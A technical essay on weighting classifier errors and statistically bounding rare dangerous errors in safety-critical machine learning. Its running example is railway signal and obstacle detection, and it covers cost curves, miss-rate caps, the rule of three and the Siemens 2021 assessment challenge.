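Safety engineers already rate consequences, and their ratings are one possible source of weights. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, has engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (how bad the injuries would be), exposure (how often the car is in the situation) and controllability (whether the driver or others could still avoid harm). Apart from zero ratings for negligible cases, severity and controllability run from 1 to 3 and exposure from 1 to 4. The standard uses a table to convert these ratings into integrity levels A to D, which amounts to adding them up. A total of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management.

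These ratings are ranks, so a severity of 3 does not mean three times the harm of a severity of 1, but they do imply a rough trade-off between severity and exposure. Under the standard's guidance, the top exposure rating covers situations that take up more than 10% of driving time, and the next one down covers 1% to 10%, so a step is about a factor of ten. Raising severity by one step and lowering exposure by one step leaves the total unchanged. The standard therefore treats an event with possibly fatal injuries about as seriously as one that is ten times as common and causes severe injuries that people usually survive. British railway accident statistics have long used a similar ratio, counting ten major injuries as one death.

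A weight that combined all three ratings (severity, exposure and controllability) would count exposure twice. Expected cost already multiplies each error's cost by how often the error occurs, so if the test set matches the operational distribution, the weight should include only severity and controllability. Suppose people are on the track in one image in 10,000. Their rarity already reduces how much missed people contribute to the average. Also giving each miss a low weight because exposure is low would leave these misses with almost no effect on the average.

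Assessors can also estimate the cost of an error from its parts. British transport planners value preventing a death at around £2 million. Suppose a false alarm causes a stop that delays 300 passengers by two minutes each, or ten hours in total. If an hour of a passenger's time is worth £15, the false alarm costs £150. If one missed person in ten would be killed, a miss costs £200,000 on average, as much as about 1,300 false alarms. If other safeguards and people's own reactions mean that only one in 1,000 would be killed, a miss costs £2,000, as much as about 13 false alarms. Two assessors who agree about the value of a life could therefore disagree by a factor of 100 about the weight of a miss, because they disagree about how often a miss leads to a death, which they can investigate.

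Filters that screen text going to and from language models also use grades. Microsoft's filter for models on its Azure cloud service rates text as safe or as low, medium or high severity in categories such as violence and self-harm. By default it blocks medium and high, and customers can change that setting. The grades rank text by severity, but they don't determine how many harmless requests a customer should be willing to block to stop one more harmful one. Whoever chooses the severity at which blocking starts makes that tradeoff.

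### Trees of related classes

Filling in a cost matrix by hand is hard when there are many classes. The six-output obstacle detector already has 30 kinds of error, and a classifier with 1,000 classes would have 999,000. Arranging the classes in a tree reduces the work to choosing a few numbers, because the penalty for confusing two classes can then increase with the distance between them in the tree.

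Lanus, Wolodkin and Freeman (2025), in *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation*, put a weight on each edge of the tree, with the weights on every path from the root to a leaf adding up to 1. To score an answer, one traces the paths from the root to the true class and to the predicted class. Edges on both paths earn credit and edges on only one of them lose it:

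score = (weight of shared edges − weight of unshared edges + 2) / 3

Suppose a track camera's tree first splits into "living thing" and "object". "Living thing" then splits into "person" and "deer", and "object" into "rock" and "fallen tree". Let the upper edges have weight *w* and the lower ones 1 − *w*. Calling a person a rock scores 0 because the two paths share no edges. Calling a person a deer scores *w*, which is 0.9 out of 1 if the upper edges have 90% of the weight and 0.1 if they have 10%. The vaguer answer "living thing" scores 0.93 in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

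Lanus and colleagues tested how the edge weights affect the scores of imaginary classifiers, using a tree with 11 classes and 100 examples of each. A "cautious" model tended to name a broader class than the true one, while an "aggressive" model tended to name a narrower or neighbouring one. Both named the exact class 18% of the time, so they could not be distinguished by plain accuracy. The scores below are relative to the best possible score for each true class.

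| Where most of the weight lies | Cautious model | Aggressive model |
|---|---|---|
| Near the root | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Spread more evenly | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Near the leaves | 0.89 | 0.74 |

The aggressive model scored slightly higher when the weight was near the root, and the cautious one scored far higher when it was near the leaves. The choice of divisor mattered just as much. When Lanus and colleagues kept the weight near the leaves but divided by the best possible score for the predicted class instead of the true class, the aggressive model scored 0.87 and the cautious one 0.62. A third model, built to give the most distant answer it could, also beat the cautious one, with 0.77. They warn that testers must design the tree carefully, and they have not yet tried the method on real classifiers.

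A more basic problem for safety is that the formula gives the same score when the true and predicted classes are swapped, so calling a person a rock and calling a rock a person both score 0, whatever the edge weights are. A tree with "stop" and "go" under the root would score every error of the signal reader as 0 and every correct answer as 1, which is the same as plain accuracy. Lanus and colleagues let testers set separate scores for failing to detect an object and for detecting one that is not there, but those scores are not part of the tree.

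The right tree also depends on what it will be used for. Lanus and colleagues point out that for work on DNA, it may be worse to call a house cat a dog than to call it a jaguar, while for a wildlife camera used in animal control, calling it a jaguar is probably worse. For the obstacle detector, a useful tree would group people, animals, trees and rocks together because the train brakes for all of them, even though a biologist would not group them that way.

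### How people judge a missed person near the track

Another option is to show people the errors and let them judge. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, did this in three experiments, each with 33 new participants who were not railway or AI experts. They watched 48 sequences of ten images showing people near railway tracks. Müller had added red highlights by hand to mark everyone a program had supposedly detected. An instruction video explained that the program only had to find people and could not judge whether they were in danger. Participants rated the program's performance from 0 to 100, first for each image and then for the whole sequence, and explained their ratings in writing.

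Perfect detection scored about 95 points. When the program missed someone who was relatively hard to see, the rating for the sequence depended heavily on where that person was.

| Position of the missed person | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the train's path, under 40 m away | 36.3 | 38.3 | 44.8 |
| In the path, 40 to 80 m | 56.9 | 53.4 | 60.4 |
| In the path, over 80 m | 62.3 | 56.6 | 67.7 |
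| Beside the path, under 40 m | 68.6 | 68.5 | 75.0 |
| Beside the path, 40 to 80 m | 76.5 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Beside the path, over 80 m | 81.9 | 80.1 | 84.9 |

No other factor had such a large effect. Whether the missed person was easy or hard to see changed the rating by only 12 points in the first experiment. In the second, false alarms averaged 79 points and misses 65. But among people and objects beside the train's path, Müller found clearly lower ratings for misses than for false alarms only within 40 metres. In their written explanations, participants mentioned people's positions more often than anything else about the scene.

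Müller concludes that evaluators may replace their assigned task with a broader one. They were asked to judge person detection but judged collision avoidance, even though they knew the program could not do it. Müller sees this as a problem for safety audits, and it is one if the audit is meant to measure a single component's performance. Another component may be responsible for working out who is in danger, and it can do so only for people the detector has found. An audit that judged collision avoidance would penalize a detector only lightly for missing people beside the track, although one of them may step in front of the train a few seconds later.

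However, the participants' behaviour was mostly right as a way of weighting errors. The harm from a miss does not depend on whether the program could have known about the danger. Missing a signal does more damage on a main line than on a siding, even if the classifier cannot tell the two apart, and an assessor should count that difference. Participants would have been biased if they had been asked how often the program finds people, but they were asked how well it had done its job, and they could reasonably think that a detector on a train is there to keep people from being run over.

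If anything, they gave position too little weight. In the first experiment, missing a distant person beside the path lowered the program's rating by about 13 points compared with perfect detection, and missing a person just in front of the train lowered it by 59. The second drop is about 4.5 times the first, but the real difference in danger is surely much larger. A scale from 0 to 100 is too narrow to show such differences well, so one should not use ratings like these directly as error weights.

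Participants considered a miss on the track worse the closer the person was, but a weight for distance should reflect the harm that a correct detection would have prevented. A train that brakes at one metre per second squared needs almost 400 metres to stop from 100 km/h, so it would hit a person 40 metres ahead even if the camera system detected them. At that speed, the most harmful misses would be of people several hundred metres away. From 25 km/h, the same train stops in about 24 metres, and the participants' ordering makes sense. Many of Müller's sequences came from a shunting yard, and the train was moving in only a quarter of them, so the ratings may suit these scenes but still be wrong for a fast line.

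Ratings also depended on how the question was asked. When the program missed somebody in plain view, participants gave the whole sequence 54 points, but their ratings of its ten images averaged 69. They judged missing a person in three images to be about as bad as missing them in all ten. A false alarm on its own lowered the rating by 16 points, but by only 6 when the program had also missed somebody. Expected cost adds errors up, and these judgements do not fit any fixed cost per image. They may be sensible, because a train does not brake in response to a single image, but they mean that an auditor has to decide what counts as one error before asking anybody how bad it is.

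Müller acknowledges limits to the experiments. Some factors overlapped. For example, sequences with large groups tended to show people in danger. Railway experts might put even more weight on danger, and AI experts might pay more attention to what the program was built to do. Still, the effect of position appeared in all three experiments with different participants, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

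### Does the exact choice matter?

Weights can change how useful a system appears without changing which version of it is best. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) studied models that answer questions about medical images. In its setup, a hospital accepts an answer without review if the model's confidence is above a threshold, and at most 20% of accepted answers may be wrong. The more answers the hospital can accept under that limit, the more work the model saves.

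Most of the study counts all errors equally, but an additional analysis sorts 41 question types into three tiers of potential harm. It compares equal weights with weights of 1, 2 and 4 and with steep weights of 1, 3 and 9. The table gives the largest share of the weighted workload that a hospital could accept if it chose the threshold perfectly. SLAKE and GMAI-MMBench are sets of test questions, and each row is a different way of estimating confidence.

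| Confidence estimate | SLAKE, equal | SLAKE, 1-2-4 | SLAKE, 1-3-9 | GMAI-MMBench, equal | GMAI-MMBench, 1-3-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BICR (trained on the model's internal states) | 34.6% | 24.6% | 19.9% | 4.5% | 7.7% |
| Model's probability that its own answer is right | 29.5% | 20.9% | 16.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Average log-probability of the answer's words | 25.1% | 15.6% | 12.1% | 10.9% | 12.4% |
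| InternalInspector (also trained on internal states) | 23.8% | 16.5% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Uncertainty about each word of the answer | 22.2% | 15.2% | 11.8% | 10.9% | 12.4% |

On SLAKE, steep weights roughly halved the usable share for every method, because the models answered 79% of low-harm questions correctly but only 43% of high-harm ones. The ranking stayed the same except that two neighbouring methods swapped places. On GMAI-MMBench, steep weights raised the usable share slightly, because the models answered 50% of high-harm questions correctly and only 38% of low-harm ones. They did better on the high-harm questions there because they were better at diagnosing diseases than at tasks such as judging image quality.

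The covariance identity predicts these directions. With steep weights, the models' overall error rate rises from 39% to 46% on SLAKE and falls from 53% to 51% on GMAI-MMBench. The usable share on SLAKE changes more than the error rate because few of the accepted answers are to high-harm questions. These questions make up 15% of the dataset, and steep weights raise their share of the workload to 38%, but they accounted for only 5% of the answers accepted using BICR under equal weights.

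A hospital could therefore choose a confidence estimate using rough weights, but it would need more precise ones to decide how many staff should review answers. The ranking of methods may be less stable elsewhere. Here, all the methods sort the same answers from the same models, and each question has a single weight, so missing a tumour counts as much as reporting one that isn't there. In the mushroom competition, the leading programs made different kinds of mistakes, and changing how much each kind counted reversed their order. Khanmohammadi and colleagues had a language model draft the harm tiers and then reviewed the tiers themselves, but no clinician validated them.

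For two classes, one can check every possible cost ratio at once. Chris Drummond and Robert Holte introduced cost curves for this purpose in 2000. The horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1 and combines the costs with the class frequencies. If *p* is the share of signals that show "stop" and a false alarm costs 1 and a miss *c*, the position is

*x* = *pc* / (*pc* + 1 − *p*)

and the height of the curve is

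normalised cost = *x* × miss rate + (1 − *x*) × false alarm rate

Here the cost is a share of what a classifier that got everything wrong would cost, which makes it the same as the weighted error rate. Each classifier gives a straight line that starts at its false alarm rate on the left and ends at its miss rate on the right. For the two signal readers A and B, with 10% of signals showing "stop", the lines pass through these points:

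| Cost of a miss | *x* | A (40 misses, 10 false alarms) | B (2 misses, 198 false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 0.36 | 1.50% | 1.49% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 0.92 | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 4.0% | 0.2% |

The lines cross at *x* = 0.35, the break-even point found earlier, where a miss counts as much as 4.9 false alarms. If the railway company thinks a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless stop and the passengers' association thinks it is 2,000 times as bad, they can agree on B without settling their dispute. Always answering "stop" also has a line, which runs from 100% on the left to 0% on the right and so passes below B's when the weight on misses is high enough. Someone with a weight of a million should prefer always answering "stop" to using either classifier, even though the train would then never move. A classifier with an adjustable threshold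 has one line for each setting, and its cost curve follows the lowest of these lines at each *x*.

This works well because two classes leave only one cost ratio to disagree about. For the six-output obstacle detector, each of the 30 errors could have its own cost, which leaves 29 ratios, too many to plot. Grouping errors by what the train does would reduce the number, but an assessor would still have to try several plausible cost matrices and check whether the same classifier comes out best each time.

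### Capping misses instead of pricing them

Many people object to putting deaths and delays on the same scale. They may think that no number of late passengers adds up to a death, or that it is wrong to let benefits to thousands of passengers outweigh a serious harm to one track worker. An average cannot represent either view. Putting a very large weight on misses does not help, because the train would then never move.

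The usual reply is to leave misses unpriced and limit them. Neyman-Pearson classification, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, asks for the classifier with the fewest false alarms among those whose miss rate is at most some cap *α*:

minimise the false alarm rate, subject to miss rate ≤ *α*

Their 1933 result gives the best rule when the probability of each image under each class is known. The rule divides the image's probability given "stop" by its probability given "go", and answers "stop" whenever the ratio is above a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses, so one raises it until the miss rate reaches *α*. In practice nobody knows these probabilities, so engineers use the classifier's own score instead and choose the threshold on held-out stop signals. If they let a share *α* of those signals score below the threshold, the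 true miss rate would exceed *α* about half the time.

Xin Tong, Yang Feng and Jingyi Jessica Li therefore proposed a stricter choice in 2018, which keeps the chance of exceeding the cap below a level the user sets. With 1,000 held-out stop signals, a cap of 1% and a 5% chance of exceeding it, their method allows at most four misses instead of ten.

Lijia Wang and colleagues developed an extension for more than two classes, ordered by severity, to sort COVID-19 patients into severe, moderate and healthy. For each group except the healthy one, they cap the probability that the classifier puts a patient into a milder group, and then they minimise the remaining errors. For a railway signal with three indications, one cap would limit how often "stop" is read as "caution" or "clear", and another would limit how often "caution" is read as "clear". The first cap treats its two errors alike, although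 reading "stop" as "clear" is worse.

The method also requires ranking the classes in a single order, which is impossible for the obstacle detector because of its smoke class. It is dangerous to mistake a person for smoke or smoke for a person, so neither class is simply more serious. An assessor would have to cap particular errors instead.

Capping misses fits well with safety integrity levels, but it still trades misses against false alarms. If the test results are again taken as the true rates, classifier C, with three misses and no false alarms, wins under a cap of 0.3%. A cap of 0.2% rules C out and leaves B, with two misses and 198 false alarms. Someone who chooses the stricter cap accepts 198 needless stops to avoid one miss, and so acts as if a miss were at least 198 times as bad as a needless stop.

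The same is true of a classifier with accurate probabilities and an adjustable threshold. If meeting the cap means answering "stop" whenever the probability of "stop" is above 0.05%, the railway is treating a miss as 1,999 times as bad as a false alarm. Calculating this implied ratio is a useful check on a cap, even for people who would never agree to name a ratio directly. If the ratio is only five, the cap is probably too loose.

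Unlike a cost, a cap on the miss rate also gives no credit for doing better than required. With a cap of 0.5%, a classifier with a miss rate of 0.5% and a false alarm rate of 0.9% beats one with rates of 0.1% and 1.0%, although most people would choose the second. Using expected cost to choose among the classifiers that meet the cap would fix this, but it would require the weights again.

A cap on the miss rate also counts every miss equally, so all the misses it allows could occur on the main line. Separate caps for the main line and the sidings would prevent that, provided there are enough test signals of each kind. The cap applies to each stop signal, so the engineers have to derive it from an hourly limit, using the number of stop signals a train meets on that line.

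Finally, the method assumes that false alarms are never dangerous. An emergency stop can throw standing passengers to the floor, and a driver who has seen many needless alarms may start to ignore them. If such harms matter, some false alarms need their own cap, and it may be impossible to meet both that cap and the one on misses. Even a single cap can be impossible to meet, and finding this out takes a very large test set when misses must be as rare as a safety integrity level requires.

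## How much test data does it take to bound the probability of a serious error?

A classifier that misses 0.1% of stop signals in the long run has about a 37% chance of missing none in a test of 1,000. At a miss rate of 0.3% the chance is 5%, and at 1% it is about one in 23,000. An error-free test is therefore strong evidence against a miss rate of 1%, but hardly any evidence against 0.1%. An upper confidence bound quantifies this reasoning. The bounds below count all misses equally, so they need changes if some misses carry more weight than others.

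### The exact bound and the rule of three

Let *p* be the probability that the classifier misses a stop signal, and *n* the number of stop signals in the test. If the signals come independently from the operational distribution, the number of misses behaves like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin. It follows the binomial distribution:

P(at most *k* misses) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over *j* = 0, 1, ..., *k*

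Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* signals out of *n*. This probability falls as the miss rate *p* rises. The upper confidence bound is the highest *p* at which this probability is still at least δ, where δ is 5% for 95% confidence. At any higher miss rate, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time.

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, recommends this bound for reporting test results and calls it essentially perfectly tight. The bound works for any classifier, however complicated, because it uses only the count of errors. Its only unverifiable assumption is that the examples are drawn independently from the distribution of interest.

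The 95% describes the method of computing bounds. If assessors used it for many classifiers, at most 5% of the bounds would be lower than the classifier's true miss rate. The probability that this particular classifier's miss rate is below its bound may differ from 95%, because it also depends on what the assessor believed before the test.

When the classifier misses nothing, only the term for *j* = 0 remains, and the bound solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = δ. For small *p* this gives

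*p* ≈ ln(1/δ) / *n*

Since ln 20 is 2.996, the 95% bound is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Braband and Schäbe (2022) give this rule for railway classifiers. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, and at 99.9% it becomes 6.9, so going from 95% to 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many tests for the same bound.

Each miss in the test raises the number on top of the fraction:

| Misses in the test | Top of the fraction | 95% bound with 1,000 stop signals | Stop signals needed for a bound of 0.1% |
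|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 0.47% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 0.63% | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 1.05% | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 1.69% | 17,000 |

The signal reader that missed five of 1,000 stop signals had an observed miss rate of 0.5%, but its true miss rate could plausibly be twice that.

As a shortcut, many researchers instead treat the observed error rate as normally distributed and add a multiple of its estimated standard error. Langford shows that this method is badly wrong when errors are rare. If the classifier makes no errors, the estimated standard error is zero, so the bound is zero too, even after a test on a single image. With one miss in 1,000, the shortcut gives a 95% bound of 0.26%, little more than half the exact bound.

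### Limits of 0.1 and 0.0001 per demand

At SIL 1, a safety function may fail dangerously on at most one demand in ten. An error-free test on 29 stop signals is enough to show this with 95% confidence. At SIL 4, the limit is one in 10,000, and the test needs 29,956 stop signals. If the classifier gets only half of the allowed failure probability and other components get the rest, the numbers roughly double, to 59 and about 60,000.

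Only stop signals count towards these totals, because a classifier cannot miss a "stop" on a signal that shows "go". If 10% of signals show "stop", a train has to pass about 300,000 signals to meet 30,000 stop signals. At ten stop signals an hour, that takes 3,000 hours, or about four months of continuous running, which is feasible. Braband and Schäbe suggest running the classifier on a train without giving it control, and they think statistical testing can work when engineers can collect the data automatically.

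A limit per hour is much harder to meet. If a train encounters ten stop signals an hour, an hourly limit of 10⁻⁸ allows one miss in a billion signals. The test would then need three billion stop signals, which would take one train 300 million hours, or 34,000 years, of running. Braband and Schäbe also require 300 million failure-free operating hours for SIL 4. They conclude that tests and operating experience can normally prove only low levels such as SIL 1.

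These totals also assume that the classifier passes. If the limit is 0.1% and the test uses 2,995 stop signals with no misses allowed, a classifier with a true miss rate of 0.05% passes only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.01% passes 74% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a classifier needs a miss rate nearly 60 times lower than the limit. A good classifier is more likely to pass a longer test that allows some misses. With 10,500 stop signals and up to five misses allowed, the classifier with a 0.05% miss rate passes 57% of the time.

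The assessor has to fix the number of tests and the number of permitted misses before testing starts. An engineer who keeps testing until the result looks good gets many chances to pass, so the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

### Two normal distributions and a threshold

An error count treats the classifier as a black box. The worked example in Braband and Schäbe's 2020 paper instead uses knowledge about the data. Its classifier sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single number that has a normal distribution in each class. For the signal reader, let the number be a colour measurement that tends to be low for "stop" and high for "go". The classifier answers "stop" if the measurement is at most *z*, and "go" otherwise.

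If the measurements for "stop" have mean *m* and spread (standard deviation) σ, the probability of a miss is

α = 1 − Φ((*z* − *m*)/σ)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most *x*. With a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, a threshold of 1.96 gives a miss rate of 2.5%.

In practice, engineers have to estimate the mean and the spread from a sample, and both estimates may be too low. Braband and Schäbe therefore replace them with confidence bounds, each of which has a probability γ of being wrong. If both bounds hold, the miss rate is at most α. If either fails, the worst case is that the classifier misses everything. The total is then at most α + 2γ. For SIL 1, they give half of the 0.1 to the hardware and the other half to the algorithm:

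0.05 = α + 2γ, with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125

Treating γ as the probability that a true value lies outside its bound requires a Bayesian interpretation with a suitable prior. Under the usual interpretation, a confidence level describes only how often the method produces bounds that hold.

They leave the calculation to the reader. For 100 measurements of stop signals with a sample mean of 0 and a sample spread of 1, the upper bound for the mean is *t*/√100, where *t* is the 98.75% point of Student's *t* distribution with 99 degrees of freedom. This comes to 0.23. The upper bound for the spread is √(99/χ²), where χ² is the 1.25% point of the chi-squared distribution with 99 degrees of freedom. This comes to 1.19. The threshold then has to be 0.23 + 1.96 × 1.19, or about 2.56.

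The paper's text describes moving the mean of the left class up, the unfavourable direction, but its formulas move it down. The formulas give a threshold of 2.10. With that threshold, the classifier would miss 5.7% of stop signals instead of 2.5% if the true mean and spread were at their unfavourable bounds.

A higher threshold costs false alarms. Suppose that "go" signals have a mean of 4 and a spread of 1, and that engineers know this exactly:

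| Measurements of stop signals | Threshold | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.56 | 7.4% |
| 1,000 | 2.13 | 3.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.01 | 2.4% |
| Mean and spread known | 1.96 | 2.1% |

Having only 100 measurements more than triples the false alarms, although the two kinds of signal look exactly as different as before.

If we apply the same method to SIL 4 and divide the budget in the same proportions, 0.000025 is left for α. The threshold would be 4.06 if the mean and spread were known, but it is about 6.1 when they are estimated from 100 measurements. At 6.1, the classifier would classify nearly every "go" signal in this example as "stop", but if the classes were further apart, 100 measurements would be enough to claim SIL 4. An error-free test would need about 424,000 stop signals for the same claim, if half of the 0.00005 went to the bound and half to the chance that the bound is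 wrong.

A sample of 100 is enough only if the measurements are assumed to follow a normal distribution. None of them is likely to be more than about three spreads from the mean, so the estimated miss rate beyond six spreads depends entirely on that assumption. Another bell-shaped curve, Student's *t* with five degrees of freedom, can have the same mean and spread but more extreme values. At a threshold of 1.96 it would give a miss rate of 2.6% instead of 2.5%, a negligible difference. At 4.06 it would give 0.17% instead of 0.0025%, and even at 6.1 the miss rate would be more than twice the SIL 4 limit. With only 100 measurements, it would often be impossible to tell which curve is right. Braband and Schäbe accept that a real application would have to justify its model.

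### The student competition of 2021

The 2020 paper ends with a research challenge about classifying points in a plane that belong to two classes. The challenge is to determine under which assumptions someone can make a safety argument for a classifier without knowing how the points arose. In 2021 Siemens turned this into a competition for student teams.

The rules, published by Siemens, describe a game between two players. An assessor secretly chooses a region of the unit square and a probability distribution, draws points from the distribution, and labels them red inside the region and green outside it. Calling a red point green is dangerous, while the opposite error only costs money. A safety expert receives the labelled points and must supply a classifier, an upper bound on the probability that it gets the next point wrong, and a justification for every assumption. Each team did this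 for three data sets. Teams that passed a first review then labelled new points, so the organisers could compare the promised error rates with the actual ones.

The conditions were much better than on a railway, because all labels were correct, the points were independent, the classes did not overlap and the distribution never changed. The target was also modest, at one dangerous error in 1,000. Even so, none of the 32 entries, from 18 universities, showed by theoretical argument that its classifier would meet the target. In more than half of the cases, the classifier did worse on the new points than its team had predicted. A few teams came close to the target or met it in practice, some of them only by raising an unacceptable number of false alarms.

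*Siemens Mobility’s AI Dependability Assessment Challenge*, one team's summary, describes a neural network trained with extra penalties for dangerous errors. The team switched to the safer answer whenever the network's output was uncertain. It estimated that the network's error rates on the three data sets were at most 15.23%, 8.63% and 5.45%, and called these bounds reliable but not guaranteed. They are between 54 and 152 times the target rate, although they may include harmless errors.

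### Does a tenfold tighter bound need a hundredfold more data?

Braband, who sat on the jury, attributed the weak results to the form of the bounds. The teams' estimates were the error rate in validation plus a margin, and in the classical formulas the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Making the margin ten times smaller therefore takes a hundred times as much data. He concluded that the approach looks hopeless without further assumptions, at least for high safety requirements.

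The best-known bound of this form comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

*p* ≤ *k*/*n* + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

For an error-free test at 95% confidence, it compares with the exact bound as follows:

| Limit on the error rate | Tests needed, exact bound | Tests needed, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 150 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 1.5 million |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 150 million |

Braband's explanation is correct only for Hoeffding's bound. With the exact bound, lowering the limit on the error probability tenfold requires ten times as many error-free tests, and meeting the competition's target requires about 3,000. Braband and Schäbe had stated the rule of three in print earlier that year.

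Hoeffding's bound is so wide because its margin is the same for every error rate. It has to allow for a classifier that is wrong half the time, whose observed error rate varies most from test to test. In a test of 3,000 inputs, that classifier's observed rate has a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. For a classifier with an error rate of 0.1%, the standard deviation is only 0.06 points. Langford gives another approximation that takes this into account:

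*p* ≤ *k*/*n* + √(2(*k*/*n*) ln(1/δ) / *n*) + 2 ln(1/δ) / *n*

If there are no errors, the first two terms are zero and the bound is about 6/*n*. This is twice the exact value but shrinks at the same rate.

The hundredfold rule does hold for a classifier that is only slightly better than its limit. To show that a true miss rate of 0.08% is below 0.1%, an assessor needs about 70,000 stop signals in a typical test. At a true rate of 0.098%, the gap to the limit is a tenth as wide, and the assessor needs between six and seven million. But if the limit and the classifier's miss rate both fall to a tenth, the assessor needs only ten times as many signals.

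### What else went wrong?

Some of the data sets were too small to verify the target error rate by counting errors. The smallest had about 1,000 points. Even an error-free test on every point would have bounded the error rate at 0.3%, three times the target, and would have left no data for training.

A team with 5,000 test points could have met the target with one dangerous error but not with two. Braband observed that many teams chose confidence levels well above 95%, which makes bounds looser. This can't have mattered much, because raising the level from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the bound for an error-free test by 2.3 and Hoeffding's margin by 1.5.

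Small samples and cautious formulas make a bound too high, so they don't explain why so many classifiers did worse than predicted. Some teams may have supplied estimates instead of bounds. A valid 95% bound should fail at most one time in 20, but an estimate without a safety margin comes out too low about half the time. The rules asked for an upper bound, but the team with the three figures above described its task as finding an error estimate that was as accurate as possible.

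Braband also found that teams were often careless about assumptions such as independence. The organisers had drawn the points independently, so the dependence probably came from the way the teams used them. A common mistake is to choose a classifier using the same data that are later used to test it. Suppose 100 variants of a signal reader each miss 0.5% of stop signals, but not the same ones. The chance that a given variant misses none of 1,000 stop signals is 0.7%, but the chance that at least one variant misses none is 49%. An engineer who picks that variant and applies the rule of three will conclude that its miss rate is below 0.3%, when it is actually 0.5%.

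The engineer can correct for this by dividing δ by the number of variants. The bound for an error-free variant then rises from 3/*n* to ln(100/0.05)/*n*, or 7.6/*n*, a modest increase. But the correction works only if the engineer chose all the variants before looking at the test results. An engineer who studies the missed signals and retrains the classifier to read them has used the test set as training data, and needs a new test set.

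Resampling can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Braband and Schäbe mention the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing one, as a possible answer to a shortage of test data, but warn that it adds little new knowledge. If a classifier reads 1,000 stop signals correctly, it will also read a million copies of them correctly. Applying the rule of three to the copies would put the miss rate below three in a million, but the original data only support a bound of three in 1,000. Near-identical frames from a train camera have the same effect. If 3,000 images show only 300 signals, and the classifier gets the images of each signal either all right or all wrong, an error-free test gives a bound of 1%, not 0.1%.

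Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, applied a more elaborate method to the competition's example data and counted all errors equally. They divided the unit square into 62,500 small cells, tested the classifier on random points in each cell, and averaged the error rates, weighting each cell by how often inputs fall into it. This gave an upper bound of 0.49% on the probability of error at 97.5% confidence, though the same classifier got 1.8% of its ordinary test points wrong.

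An upper bound that is less than a third of the observed error rate cannot be right unless the test set was tiny or unrepresentative. The arithmetic is also unclear, because the bound follows from the published formula only if the figures listed as variances are actually standard deviations. If they are variances, the bound is 0.88%, which is still only half the test error. Much of the gap probably comes from cells without data. For these cells, Zhao and colleagues took the classifier's most frequent answer as the true class, so a cell where it was always wrong would count as error-free. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the classifier does very badly in some regions.

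Another entry, by Deutschmann and Timpl, offered guarantees of local robustness, which means that small changes to an input will not change the network's answer. Such a guarantee can be proved mathematically, with no statistical uncertainty. However, the unchanged answer may be wrong, and the proof does not cover new inputs outside the tested neighbourhoods, so it does not bound the error probability without further assumptions.

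The false alarms that some teams accepted matter too, because a team could meet any target for dangerous errors by calling every point red.

### Bounds that count the training data

A held-out test set uses up labelled examples that could have improved the classifier. Statistical learning theory offers bounds that use the same examples for training and assessment. These bounds need an extra term because the training algorithm chose the classifier for its good results on those examples, and some of that success may be luck.

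In the simplest case, the algorithm chooses from a fixed list of *M* classifiers and finds one that makes no errors on *n* training examples. A classifier with an error rate of *p* has a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of fitting them all by luck. The probability that any classifier on the list with an error rate of *p* or more does so is at most *M*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ gives

*p* ≈ (ln *M* + ln(1/δ)) / *n*

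If *M* is 1, this is the rule of three again. The term ln *M* measures the complexity of the model. Langford presents a more general version, the Occam's razor bound, as the explanation of overfitting, in which a flexible model does well on its training data and badly on new data.

For neural networks, the extra term is large. A network with a million 32-bit parameters is one of 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible networks, so ln *M* is about 22 million. To bound the error rate at 0.1%, the engineers would need 22 billion training examples without an error, whereas 3,000 error-free held-out examples would give the same bound. They would need fewer training examples if they could compress the trained network with a coding scheme fixed in advance. If it fits into 10,000 bits, about seven million are enough.

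Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, proposed using bounds of this type in the hazard analysis of a safety-critical system. If the bound were too high, the engineers would add training data and try again. Kaindl and Kramer reported that a then-recent bound for compressed networks ranked models in roughly the right order but was orders of magnitude away from the measured errors. Each round of their procedure also gives the engineers another chance to pass, so δ would have to cover all the rounds together. They describe the procedure's use of statistics as heuristic.

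Another approach had already come closer for small networks. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy proved upper bounds of roughly 16% to 22% on the error rate of networks that sorted handwritten digits into two groups and got about 3% wrong. Later researchers tightened such bounds, partly by using some of the data to choose a good starting point and the rest to compute the bound. In 2025 Marc Finzi and colleagues derived bounds for large language models, which have billions of parameters. These bounds help explain why large models work on new data, but they limit only the average loss in predicting the next piece of text, which can be low even if a model fails badly on rare inputs. A safety assessor needs a bound on rare, dangerous errors.

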